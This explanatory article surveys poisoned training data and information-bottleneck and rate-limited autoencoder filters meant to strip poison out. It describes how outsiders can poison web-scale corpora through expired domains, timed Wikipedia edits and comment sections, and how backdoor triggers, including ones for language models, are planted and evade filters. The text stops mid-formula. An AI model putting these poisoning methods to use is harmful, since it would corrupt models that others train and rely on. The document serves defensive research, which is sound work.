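# Information-bottleneck filtering of poisoned pretraining data

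## Poisoned training data and the proposal to compress it clean

Data poisoning means altering or adding training examples so that a machine-learning model trained on them misbehaves. Information-bottleneck filtering is one proposed defence. Before training starts, a program compresses every example into a code that can hold only a limited amount of information, then rebuilds the example from that code. This is meant to remove the poison while preserving the picture or document. *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) develops the idea for images and tests it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two benchmarks of 60,000 very small photographs each, and on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a larger photo collection. A result on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence about how the method would perform on the web crawls, with billions of items, that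 many commercial models train on.

### Why outsiders can poison a web corpus

Nobody reads a dataset of several billion items before training on it, and the people who assemble it don't control the web pages it comes from. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, point out that computer security normally uses firewalls and passwords to keep strangers out, whereas dataset builders accept data from them. Anyone can leave corrupted files on the web for a crawler to collect.

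Most research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could get poisoned data into the training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images anew. Some of the listed domains have lapsed, so an attacker can buy them and serve different images. The team calculated that $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which list roughly 400 and 750 million captioned images. Training sets also use periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, and a malicious edit that is live when a snapshot is taken stays in it even if an editor reverts the edit minutes later. The team estimated that an attacker could get such edits into 6.5% of English articles, though this leaves out bans and rate limits, which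 would probably keep a real attacker below that figure.

Poisoning can work even when it affects only a tiny share of the training data. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in a local copy of LAION-400M, 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained an image-text model on it. The attack made the model misclassify the targeted picture 60% of the time.

In 2022 the same team searched two datasets for signs that somebody had bought domains for this purpose, and found none. Six datasets now publish a hash of each image, which exposes any later change. But harmless resizing changes the hash too, so the check also rejects usable images. Of the 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. Hashes also can't help if the poison was on the page from the start.

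*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier incident in which Microsoft's chatbot Tay picked up offensive statements from its users, but Tay learned from live conversation, not from a crawl. Newer evidence about crawls comes from *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which traced the output of tools that opponents of AI run against crawlers. One is a poisoning service that returns fluent but wrong text and code. The others are "tarpits", which trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages. The team verified 564 distinct documents from these tools in the January to June 2026 crawls of Common Crawl, the public web archive from which many text corpora start. They also found one tarpit page, from an earlier crawl, in FineWeb, a released corpus for training language models. Only 14 of the 564 documents came from the poisoning service,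 and the team trained no model on any of this material, so the study provides evidence that junk gets in but little evidence about harm.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied public comment sections, where people can add text to pages they don't own. They found comments on 3.4% of crawled pages, inserted text into stored copies of those pages, and ran the copies through a standard cleaning pipeline. Multiplying the survival rates gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a randomly crawled page ends up in the training corpus. For comparison, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the open corpus whose pipeline they used. This comparison overstates how much text an attacker could insert, since it assumes that they try every page and that the live sites have no spam protection. But an attacker would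 need to reach far fewer pages if, as other researchers have found, about 250 documents can plant a backdoor.

### Three kinds of poison

Poisons differ in what they are for, and this affects how much of the data they have to touch.

Unlearnable examples are correctly labelled images with small perturbations that make a model trained on them fail on clean images. Someone might alter their selfies this way before posting them, to avoid helping a company train a face-recognition system. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) proposed adding noise that no viewer would notice, changing each pixel by at most 8 steps on the usual 0–255 brightness scale. The noise is easier to learn than the picture, so the model links the noise to the label and learns little else. When every CIFAR-10 training image was altered, a standard classifier's accuracy on clean test images fell from about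 95% to between 16% and 20%.

The effect nearly disappears when some of the data stays clean. With 80% of the images altered, accuracy was about 87%, compared with 84% for a model trained only on the clean fifth. The altered images were nearly useless for training, but they didn't make the clean ones less useful. An attacker therefore has to alter practically the whole dataset to sabotage a whole model this way. An owner who wants to protect only their own images can alter fewer. When Huang and colleagues altered all the training photos of 50 of the more than 10,000 people in a face dataset, the model recognised those 50 only 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else.

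Unlearnable examples therefore often benefit the owner of the pictures. Yu and colleagues describe such perturbations as a promising form of data protection and call the people who want to remove them "data exploiters". A working filter can rescue a sabotaged dataset, but it can also let a company train on pictures whose owners tried to withhold them. Many people have a stake in the second use. Zhang and colleagues cite 250,000 downloads in five days for Nightshade, a related tool that artists use to alter their images before posting them.

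A targeted clean-label poison is a correctly labelled training example, perturbed to make the trained model misclassify one chosen input. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email. The retailer can't edit the competitor's message, but can send innocent-looking mail to people whose inboxes feed the filter's training set. In the image version, the poison looks to a person like an ordinary member of its class, but its features inside the network are close to those of the chosen target.

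Very few such examples may be enough. Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the last layer of an existing network, on 1,800 photos of dogs and fish plus a single poison, and the attack worked in all 1,099 trials. Average accuracy on other images dropped by only 0.2 points. This setup is unusually easy to attack because the layer had more adjustable weights than there were training images. When they retrained a whole network on CIFAR-10, the attack needed about 50 poisons and worked at most 60% of the time. In both cases the attacker knew the network and its parameters.

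A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature, the trigger. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) demonstrated backdoors in classifiers for handwritten digits and US street signs. In the standard example, retold in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025), a model reads ordinary stop signs correctly but misreads those with a sticker. The backdoor benefits whoever can present the trigger to the finished model. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the planted behaviour appears, and clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on unaltered test data. An attacker wants both to be high, since poor clean accuracy would expose the attack. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier work in which altering 0.001% of an uncurated dataset was enough for some backdoors and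 targeted attacks.

*A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) lists text triggers ranging from a missing letter or a nonsense word to sentence structure, topic and style, such as a question in mock-Shakespearean English. The mock-Shakespearean question is an example of semantic poison, which works through the content, meaning, style or pairing of examples rather than through small changes to pixels or characters.

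### Finding the poison, rewriting the data, or training differently

Detection means finding the bad items and dropping them, which has the advantage of leaving the good items unchanged. But the bad items have to be distinguishable, and correct labels and near-normal model accuracy remove two of the obvious clues. The ordinary quality filters used in building corpora don't provide other clues. Zhang and colleagues ran three published poisoning attacks through such filters, and the poisoned versions survived at rates within 6.4 percentage points of their clean counterparts. Engineers built those filters to catch badly formed pages, so this result doesn't show how well purpose-built detectors work. Detection also can't help when an attacker has altered the entire dataset, because dropping the bad items would leave nothing.

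Training-time defences change how the model learns and leave the data unchanged. The best-known is adversarial training, which trains the model on inputs repeatedly perturbed to raise its error. Huang and colleagues found that their noise, even when slightly strengthened, lowered an adversarially trained model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 only to 79%. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) soon introduced noise designed to withstand adversarial training. Adversarial training is also slow, and Yu and colleagues give the computation it requires as a main reason to seek alternatives.

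Purification rewrites every training example before training, to remove poison without having to find it. Training then proceeds as usual. The clean examples are rewritten too, and lose some information in the process. Simple purifiers already exist for images, such as heavy JPEG compression or conversion to greyscale, but according to Yu and colleagues each one works against only some perturbations. They wanted a single compressor that would work against all of them, and built a two-stage image filter around it.

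### Autoencoders and the measurement of information

The compressor is a kind of autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, called the code, and the decoder turns the code back into an image. Training adjusts both networks so that the output resembles the input. A short code forces the encoder to leave things out, but a single number with enough decimal places can hold a great deal, so information theory's measures are a better way to set the limit than length.

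Take a toy dataset with four equally common pictures: a cat or a dog, each with or without a faint stripe. Entropy is the average uncertainty about which picture comes next:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here the uncertainty is 2 bits, or two yes-or-no questions. Mutual information is how much seeing the code reduces this uncertainty. If the code records only the animal, 1 bit of uncertainty remains (stripe or no stripe), so the mutual information between picture and code is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. A one-bit code can record the animal or the stripe, but not both.

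Now make the code unreliable, so that it names the right animal nine times in ten. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution p lies from a reference distribution q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p log₂(p/q)

For a cat picture, the code is "cat" with probability 0.9 and "dog" with probability 0.1. Its divergence from a reference of even odds is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. A perfectly reliable code would give 1 bit and a coin toss would give 0. By symmetry, dog pictures also give 0.53 bits, so the average is 0.53, which in this case equals the mutual information between picture and code. In general, the average divergence from a fixed reference is at least as large as the mutual information, so limiting the divergence also limits how much information the code carries about the picture.

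A variational autoencoder, or VAE, uses this fact. For each number in the code, its encoder produces a mean and a spread, and the decoder receives a random draw from the normal distribution with that mean and spread. The reference is the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and spread 1. If the encoder produced this distribution for every image, the divergence would be zero and the decoder would receive pure noise. To convey any information about the image, the encoder has to give different images different means or shrink the spread, and either change raises the divergence.

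Training a VAE thus trades two quantities against each other. The rate is the average amount of information that the code carries about the input, which the KL divergence bounds from above. The distortion is the measured difference between input and reconstruction, usually squared error for images. Yu and colleagues train their rate-constrained VAE to minimise

distortion + λ × max(KL, KL target)

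where λ sets how heavily the rate counts. Above the target, extra information costs something. Below it the second term is constant, so training has no reason to squeeze further. A lower KL target means a tighter bottleneck. (Programs usually report these values in nats, which use natural logarithms; 1 nat is about 1.44 bits.)

### How much damage counts as a lot

Image researchers usually report distortion as peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, in decibels. It compares the largest possible pixel value with the mean squared error (MSE) between two images:

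PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / MSE)

A higher PSNR means the two images are closer, and doubling every error lowers it by about 6 dB. The noise limit for unlearnable examples is 8 out of 255. If every pixel is off by 8, the mean squared error is 64, the ratio is 65,025 / 64 ≈ 1,016, and the PSNR is about 30 dB. If some pixels are off by less than the limit, the PSNR is higher.

If the noise uses its full allowance and a filter removes it perfectly without changing anything else, the output has a PSNR of 30 dB relative to the poisoned input, which serves as a rough yardstick. An output with a much higher PSNR must still contain some of the noise. At 25 dB, the filter has changed the image by about three times as much, in squared error, as removing the noise required, and some of that change has probably affected the picture itself. PSNR doesn't distinguish noise removal from damage to the picture,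 so researchers also train a classifier on the filtered images and measure its clean accuracy.

In the toy dataset, the stripe and the animal take up one bit each, so an information limit alone gives an encoder no reason to drop the stripe first. Training pushes a one-bit encoder to keep the animal because losing it causes more distortion. A reconstruction with the wrong animal has large errors all over, while one with a missing stripe is off by a few brightness levels. Other poisons may not be dropped first. Leaving out a false claim in a document, or a pair of sunglasses that serves as a trigger in a portrait, may add as much distortion as leaving out anything around it. The method therefore depends on the information limit removing the poison before it removes what the model should learn.

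## What a bottleneck keeps and what it discards

The word "bottleneck" refers to two training objectives that discard different things. One rewards a code for predicting a label, while the other rewards it for letting a decoder rebuild the input. Most image filters of the kind described above use the second.

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, proposed the label-based objective because ordinary lossy compression leaves a question open. Before compressing anything, somebody has to choose how to measure distortion, and that choice already decides which features of the signal matter. For a speech recording, nobody knows the right measure. But a second variable often shows what matters: the transcript if the aim is to recognise speech, or the speaker's name if the aim is to identify the speaker. They therefore looked for a code Z that carries as little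 as possible about the input X and as much as possible about a chosen target Y:

minimise I(X;Z) − β × I(Z;Y)

I(X;Z) is the mutual information between input and code, and I(Z;Y) is the mutual information between code and target. The weight β is how many bits of I(X;Z) are worth adding to gain one bit of I(Z;Y). At β = 0 the best code is empty, and raising β lets the code keep more detail.

An autoencoder under a rate limit has a different aim:

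minimise average squared error + λ × I(X;Z)

The formula doesn't use labels, and λ is how much one more bit must reduce the squared error to be worth keeping. The VAE that Yu and colleagues trained is a practical version that replaces I(X;Z) with the KL divergence.

Suppose somebody labels the four pictures in the toy dataset of cats and dogs by whether they have the faint stripe. With room for one bit, an information bottleneck keeps the stripe, since knowing the animal doesn't help predict the label. An autoencoder with room for one bit still keeps the animal.

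The two objectives are mathematically similar. Tishby and colleagues showed that theirs also has an implicit distortion measure, the KL divergence between the label probabilities given the input and the label probabilities given the code. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020) mentions a later link to a standard coding problem with "logarithmic loss", in which the decoder outputs probabilities and incurs a larger loss the less probability it gave to the truth. Both objectives trade bits against errors, but one measures errors in the reconstructed picture and the other measures errors in predicting the label.

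### How a rate limit divides its bits

Rate-distortion theory, which goes back to Claude Shannon, gives the lowest rate at which any code can keep the average distortion below a chosen level. The answer is simple when the data consist of independent Gaussian components and distortion is squared error. Bringing a component with variance σ² down to a remaining error D costs

½ log₂(σ² / D) bits

Each extra bit cuts a component's remaining error to a quarter, so the next bit reduces the error most where the remaining error is largest. The best scheme assigns bits there until the remaining errors are equal, at a value θ called the water level. Information theorists call this procedure water-filling. A component whose variance is already below θ gets no bits, and the decoder fills in its average value.

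Take three components and a water level of 0.01:

| Variance of the component | Rate (bits) | Squared error left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.32 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.66 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.001 |

The code uses 4.98 bits in total and discards the smallest component. In photographs, broad areas of light and dark usually have large variances and fine texture has small ones, so heavy compression blurs the picture.

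On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, noise of 8/255 has a mean square of about 0.001 per pixel, the same as the variance of the smallest component in the table. A rate limit automatically removes such noise only from components that contain nothing else. If the noise shifts a picture along a component with variance 1, the encoder keeps the noise along with the picture because it cannot separate the two.

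### A rare pattern in the pictures

Poison often isn't Gaussian at all. Consider one fixed pattern that somebody has added to 1% of the images. An encoder that recognises the pattern needs only a yes-or-no flag, which is very cheap because the answer is nearly always no:

−0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.081 bits per image

At water level θ, a small increase in rate lowers the squared error by 2θ ln 2 per bit, which is about 0.0139 when θ is 0.01. The flag takes 0.081 bits, so it is worth keeping only if it lowers the squared error by at least 0.081 × 0.0139 ≈ 0.0011.

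Without a flag, the decoder's best option is to add 1% of the pattern to every image. The average squared error is then 0.01 × 0.99 times the pattern's squared norm, which is the sum of its squared pixel values. For a pattern of norm 1, this error is about 0.0099, almost nine times the penalty for the flag, so an ideal encoder keeps the pattern. It drops a pattern of norm 0.1, because the error is only about 0.0001. The error equals the penalty for a complete flag at a norm of about 0.34.

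A bottleneck therefore needs few bits to keep a low-entropy pattern, and drops it when its energy is low. Poison can survive even when it is rare. If the pattern appears in 0.001% of images, a thousandth of the original share, the break-even norm rises only from 0.34 to 0.50, because the number of bits the flag takes per poisoned image grows with the logarithm of the rarity. In practice, a network that sees very few examples may never learn a separate flag for them, which would help the defender.

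A pattern can also be hard to see and still have high energy. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each), and a pattern that shifts every value by 8/255 is hard to see but has a norm of about 1.7. An ideal encoder in this example keeps the pattern. Dropping it would require a water level of about 0.3, which would also leave the component with variance 0.1 with no bits. Real photographs have many more than three components, and trained encoders aren't ideal, so these figures can't predict how a particular filter will perform, but they show that a rate limit doesn't necessarily remove a pattern just because people can't see it.

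### The deep variational bottleneck

The original algorithm of Tishby and colleagues repeatedly updates tables of probabilities, which is hopeless for photographs. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replaced the tables with neural networks. Their encoder works like a VAE's, but in place of the decoder a classifier tries to predict the label from the random draw. Training minimises the average of

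−log q(y|z) + β × KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z))

The first term is the usual classification loss, where q(y|z) is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The second is the VAE's penalty, where p(z|x) is the code's distribution and r(z) is the standard normal distribution. β multiplies this penalty, so a large β means a tight bottleneck. This β corresponds roughly to 1/β in Tishby's version. Alemi and colleagues point out that an ordinary VAE is a special case of an unsupervised version of their method, with β fixed at 1.

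"Deep Variational Information Bottleneck" reports a test on ImageNet that used features from an existing network as inputs. With β, the weight of the penalty on information kept in the code, set to 0.01, the classifier reached 80.12% accuracy while its code carried only about 45 bits about each image. Without the penalty, the code carried over 10,000 bits and accuracy was 78.87%. Most of what the features contained was evidently unnecessary for naming the object. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the method lowered the error rate from 1.38% to 1.13%, but errors rose sharply when the code carried less than log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, the minimum for telling ten digits apart.

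The bottleneck also seemed to protect against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered by an attacker to make a trained model err. Alemi and colleagues altered 30 correctly classified photos to get them labelled "soccer ball". The attack always worked on the ordinary networks but only 17 times out of 30 on the bottleneck network, though all 30 attempts still made that network predict a wrong label. Attacking the bottleneck network also took much larger changes, with an average norm of 43 compared with 6.5 for a matching network without the bottleneck. The proposed explanation is that the network maps each image to a random range of possible codes, and this randomness tends to obscure small, peculiar changes to the image.

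### Doubts about the robustness results

Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, suspected that the attacks were failing for another reason, called gradient obfuscation. Most attacks follow the slope of the model's error to find a harmful change. If the error surface is flat or jagged, the slope is a poor guide, and the attack can miss nearby harmful changes.

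On MNIST, an attacker who may change each pixel by half the brightness range can turn every image solid grey, and no classifier can then beat the 10% accuracy of guessing. The bottleneck models scored above 10% under a simple one-step attack of this size, so the attack must have missed much more damaging changes. With smaller changes and a multi-step attack, the team drove accuracy to zero by restarting the search from enough random points.

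Korshunova and colleagues also tested a related method on CIFAR-10, with a tighter bound on the same objective. Under their strongest combination of attacks, the accuracy of undefended networks fell to 0% and the best bottleneck network reached 15.8%, but results varied widely between training runs that differed only in their random seed. The team considered the evidence inconclusive on whether bottlenecks are really better than no defence. Earlier researchers had reported 45.8% for an adversarially trained network, though under a weaker attack.

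They also built a small problem with a known answer. One feature ranged from -10 to 10 and always had the same sign as the label. Another ranged from -1 to 1 and matched the label's sign only 90% of the time. A perfect bottleneck needs to keep only one bit, the sign of the large feature. The trained network also relied on the small feature, so an attacker could fool it by shifting that feature by 1. Training may therefore keep a fragile feature that a perfect bottleneck would discard.

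Later work has addressed part of the criticism. *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2022) describes a variant that passed several checks for gradient obfuscation, such as whether stronger attacks do more damage than weak ones. It was less accurate than the ordinary deep bottleneck on clean CIFAR-10 images. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that the standard bottleneck measure does not track how vulnerable a network is to attack, and offers a replacement that does.

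In *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*, Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues (2026) report a network with 84.0% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 51.9% under AutoAttack, a demanding standard set of attacks. But they trained the network on adversarial examples and taught it to imitate a larger network that was already robust. Their compression term compares the two networks' internal features and doesn't directly limit the rate. They also cite research attributing the robustness to adversarial training, with imitation only passing it on. The 51.9% is therefore poor evidence of what a bottleneck can do alone.

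Even a solid result of this kind would be weak evidence about poisoning. A perturbation that first appears at test time had no connection with the labels during training, so the information-bottleneck objective favored discarding it. In poisoned training data, however, the perturbation helps predict the label.

### A trigger that predicts the label

Suppose a dataset has ten equally common classes. An attacker adds a trigger to 1% of the images, chosen without regard to class, and relabels them all "dog". If the code already records each image's true class, should it also record the trigger?

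The flag again costs 0.081 bits per image. If the image really is a dog, the flag doesn't help to predict its label, which is "dog" either way. For the other nine classes the flag settles whether the label is true or false, which was uncertain by 0.081 bits. On average it adds 0.9 × 0.081 ≈ 0.073 bits about the label. In Tishby's version of the objective, recording the trigger pays off if

β × 0.073 > 0.081

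or once β exceeds about 1.11. The digit classifiers of Alemi and colleagues did best with settings that correspond to a β between 100 and 1,000, far above this threshold. Making the poison rarer doesn't help, because the cost and the benefit shrink together and the threshold stays at 1.11. Making the trigger fainter doesn't help either, so long as the encoder can still detect it, since energy doesn't appear in the objective.

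An encoder can do even better by storing the given label, even when it is false, instead of the true class plus a flag. This takes 3.3213 bits per image, slightly less than the 3.3219 needed to store the true class alone, because the false labels make the classes a little less even. The code that contains the backdoor is therefore both shorter and more useful for predicting the given labels than the code that stores the true class.

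Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk proved in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (2018) that if each input has exactly one label, a code that copies the label is optimal for every β above 1 in Tishby's version, and the best code is empty for β below 1. Adjusting β therefore can't produce a code that keeps the true class and drops the trigger.

A hard limit on the rate doesn't avoid this problem. Kolchinsky and colleagues showed that if the limit is too low to store every label, one optimal solution is to copy the label for a random share of the images and store nothing for the rest. In every optimal solution, the code depends on the image only through its given label, so a cat with the trigger that is labeled as a dog is treated the same as a real dog. Tightening the bottleneck therefore makes the model lose real dogs along with poisoned cats.

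Unlearnable examples cause a related problem, even though their labels are correct. If each class has its own perturbation, an encoder can infer the label from either the picture or the perturbation and produce exactly the same code. The objective depends only on how much information the code carries, so it does not favor the picture. Ordinary training tends to use the perturbation because it is easier to learn.

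### What happens with false labels in practice

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?*, tested deep bottleneck networks on CIFAR-10 after giving some images wrong labels. When 40% of labels were wrong in a pattern, with some classes mistaken for particular others, an ordinary network reached 77.8% accuracy and the bottleneck network 73.8%. When 50% were wrong at random, the ordinary network reached 79.4% and the bottleneck network fell to 10%, no better than guessing. That drop may be due as much to unstable training as to the objective, so the smaller gap in the first test is probably more informative.

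They also proved a bound on how much irrelevant material can get into a code that predicts the label well and carries little else. The bound applies only to parts of the input that are independent of the label, such as the weather in a photo of a dog, if the weather varies in the same way for every class. It doesn't cover a trigger, because an attacker deliberately ties the trigger to a label.

Training on backdoored data can even lead a network to discard information about the image and keep information about the attacker's trigger. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with several backdoor attacks and estimated how much information the last hidden layer held about the input. The networks had random noise in their layers, which makes the information measurable, but their training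 objective had no bottleneck term. In one test, they poisoned 10% of the images with Blend, an attack that mixes a faint second image, the trigger, into the whole picture. The trigger shared 0.1936 nats (about 0.28 bits) of information with the training labels. By the end of training, it shared about 0.30 nats with the model's predictions, close to the maximum possible of 0.325.

The team then looked only at the poisoned images. These all contain the trigger, so any remaining information in the hidden layer must come from differences between the pictures. For Blend, that information fell to nearly zero, which means the network had learned to treat the poisoned images almost identically, whatever they showed.

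The result depended on the attack. With BadNets, whose trigger is a small visible patch, the hidden layer kept a good deal of information about the rest of the picture. With WaNet, which bends the image slightly, the amount was in between when 10% of the images were poisoned, but at 1% it also dropped to almost zero. Liu and colleagues suggest that Blend's overlay damages the picture's own features, which makes them easier to discard. They measured ordinary training on two small image datasets and didn't test a filter.

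### Making a label-based bottleneck work against backdoors

A defender who wants a label-based bottleneck to drop the trigger needs something other than the label to tell the trigger from the real features. In *Backdoor Defense via Deconfounded Representation Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) used the speed of learning, assuming that a network learns the link between trigger and label before it learns the classes' real features. In their tests, a network's error on backdoored images was close to zero after five passes through the data, while it still made many mistakes on clean ones.

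Their defence trains two networks. The first trains on the poisoned data for only a few passes and then stops, so that it has learned the backdoor and little else. The second is the one the defender will use, and its objective has three parts:

minimise β × I(Z;X) − I(Z;Y) + I(Z;R)

Z is the second network's code, and R is the code of the first network, which is backdoored. The first two terms are an information bottleneck, and the last penalises information that Z shares with R. If the trigger dominates R, this penalty is larger when Z also records the trigger.

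The penalty requires an estimate of how much information Z and R share. A third network provides this estimate by learning to distinguish real pairs of codes (those from the same image) from shuffled pairs. The second network is trained to make the two kinds of pair indistinguishable, which they are if Z and R are independent.

The defence also gives each image a weight equal to the first network's error on it divided by the sum of both networks' errors. If the first network's error is 0.01 and the second's is 1, the weight is about 0.01. If both errors are 1, the weight is 0.5. Backdoored images, which the first network has already learned, therefore have little influence on the second network's training.

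The bottleneck is weaker than it looks in the formula. To make training easier, the team removed the randomness from the code, which turned the rate term into a penalty on the code's squared length. That penalty no longer limits information, because a code without randomness can store any amount of detail in its decimal places, however short it is, and its KL divergence from a normal distribution is infinite. Any protection must come mainly from the comparison with the backdoored network and the weights, since the label term on its own rewards keeping the trigger.

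The team poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training data with six different attacks. The defence reduced the average attack success rate from 99.7% to 1.6%. Clean accuracy averaged 87.0% with the defence, compared with 85.1% for undefended networks trained on the same poisoned data and 89.1% for an undefended network trained on clean data. With the defence, average attack success was 1.8% on a set of German traffic signs and 0.9% on a subset of ImageNet. The best of the five rival defences had average attack success rates of 4.5%, 3.4% and 2.4% on CIFAR-10, the traffic signs and the ImageNet subset, respectively. Training with the defence took 11% to 17% longer than usual.

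The weak cases fit the assumption about speed. WaNet had the highest success rate of the six attacks on CIFAR-10, at 4.2%, which the team attributes to its subtle warping being harder for the first network to pick up. On the traffic signs, the highest rate was 5.4%, for an attack that leaves labels correct and blends its trigger into the background, and three of the rival defences did slightly better against it. With half of the CIFAR-10 images poisoned, success rates were still between 1.5% and 8.8% for the four attacks tested, but clean accuracy under WaNet was only 70%.

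The team acknowledged that the defence fails if the first network does not learn the backdoor. They tested one attack designed to slow that learning, and it succeeded only 4.3% of the time. They think the attack failed because its perturbations were tailored to one trained network and lost their effect on a freshly initialised one. This leaves open whether a backdoor could be slow to learn for a reason that persists across networks, for instance because its trigger is as complicated as the classes.

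The assumption about speed also doesn't hold for every kind of bad data. Huang, Sun and colleagues based their remedy for wrong labels on the opposite observation, that networks fit correctly labelled images first and memorise the mistakes later. Both observations can be right, because a network can learn a repeated trigger as a simple rule but has to memorise random mistakes one by one. A defender therefore has to know which kind of problem the data have before deciding whether to trust what a network learns early. For unlearnable examples the comparison may fail altogether, because if every image has an easy perturbation, the first network can learn the whole dataset and leave no harder images for the second to learn from.

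All of these defences also need a class label for every training item. Items in the benchmark datasets have one, but most pages in a general web crawl don't.

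## How a rate-limited autoencoder weakens image perturbations

A variational autoencoder can filter a dataset without using its labels. Yu and colleagues trained one directly on poisoned images, with no clean examples, using the loss described earlier, which adds squared error to a penalty on KL divergence above the KL target. The squared error compares each reconstruction with the poisoned image, so the loss rewards the network for reproducing the perturbation along with the picture. If the perturbation disappears, it must be because keeping it would have taken up too much of the code for too small a reduction in squared error.

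### One pass through the filter

Take a CIFAR-10 photo to which somebody has added noise. The encoder gives each number in the code a mean μ and a spread σ, and the decoder builds an image from random draws. For one number, the KL term is

KL = ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

Suppose σ is the same for every image and the draws for all images together follow a standard normal distribution. The average KL is then −ln σ. An average of 1 nat gives σ = 0.37, so the random noise in this number is more than a third as wide as the variation across the dataset. This noise hides small differences between images. At 3 nats, σ is 0.05 and much more detail gets through.

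The KL target therefore works like a bitrate setting. *Taming Audio VAEs via Target-KL Regularization* (Seetharaman and Kumar, 2026) uses it this way to train audio autoencoders at chosen bitrates. For CIFAR-10, the full system of Yu and colleagues uses targets of 1.0 and 3.0. These are presumably averages over the code, because a total of 3 nats for a whole image would be enough to distinguish only about 20 alternatives.

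After training the VAE, the defender passes every image through it again, saves each reconstruction with the image's original label, and trains a classifier on these pairs.

### Tightening the bottleneck

Yu and colleagues tested this on three unlearnable versions of CIFAR-10. EM is the noise Huang and colleagues introduced in 2021, and REM is a later noise designed to withstand adversarial training. LSP adds smooth blocks of colour, in the same pattern for every image of a class. ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, correctly classifies 94.6% of clean test images after training on clean data. Its accuracy fell to 12.3% when it was trained on data poisoned with EM, 22.4% with REM and 13.1% with LSP.

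The team trained VAEs with different KL targets and then trained a ResNet-18 on each set of reconstructions. When the target was high, the reconstructions were close to the poisoned images and still contained much of the perturbation. Lowering the target reduced the PSNR and raised the classifier's clean accuracy. Lowering it too far reduced accuracy again, because the VAE was removing features the classifier needed.

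The team found the same trade-off when it tested its fuller system against eight attacks. That system also subtracts an estimate of the perturbation before it rebuilds the image, so the figures don't describe a plain VAE. With only the tight target of 1.0, accuracy was between 81% and 84% for every attack. The looser target of 3.0 gave better images but left some of the poison in them. With only that target, accuracy was about 91% or 92% for four attacks, including EM, but 67% for LSP and 52% for OPS, an attack that changes a single pixel, often to its maximum value.

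### Comparison with JPEG

Any filter that blurs images enough will weaken faint noise, so the VAE should be compared with a simpler one. JPEG splits an image into small blocks, represents each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the finer patterns more coarsely. Its rounding doesn't depend on the dataset, whereas a VAE learns from the dataset what to keep. Yu and colleagues ran JPEG at seven quality settings, from 2 to 90 on its usual scale, and found that the VAE gave better clean accuracy at similar PSNR.

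Two filters with the same PSNR change the poisoned images by the same total amount, but they may remove different amounts of the perturbation. The EM and REM perturbations have a norm of about 1.5 with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, or a squared error of about 2.25 per image. A CIFAR image filtered to a PSNR of 28 dB has a squared error of about 4.9. Removing the whole perturbation would account for less than half of this error, and the rest would be damage to the picture.

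Yu and colleagues conclude that VAEs are much better than JPEG at eliminating perturbations for a given reconstruction quality. The accuracy figures can't fully distinguish this from the possibility that a VAE's blurring harms a classifier less than JPEG's rounding does. In the team's tests, heavy JPEG compression lowered accuracy from 94.6% to 85.5% even on clean data. Either way, the defender gets a more useful dataset from the VAE.

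### Why strong perturbations might suffer most

Yu and colleagues offer a theory of why VAEs prefer to remove these perturbations. It begins with what makes a perturbation effective. Imagine two equally common classes and two independent features, both normally distributed. One feature is useful because its average differs between the classes. The other has the same distribution in both, so the best classifier ignores it. The weight that this classifier puts on a feature is

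w = difference between the class averages / variance within a class

With several features on each side, the division becomes multiplication by the inverse of a covariance matrix. The decision boundary lies halfway between the class averages.

Now an attacker makes the irrelevant feature depend on the class. The best classifier for the altered data gives it a weight too, and this moves the boundary along the useful feature by a distance

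d = |w_s × (v_s − m_s)| / |w_c|

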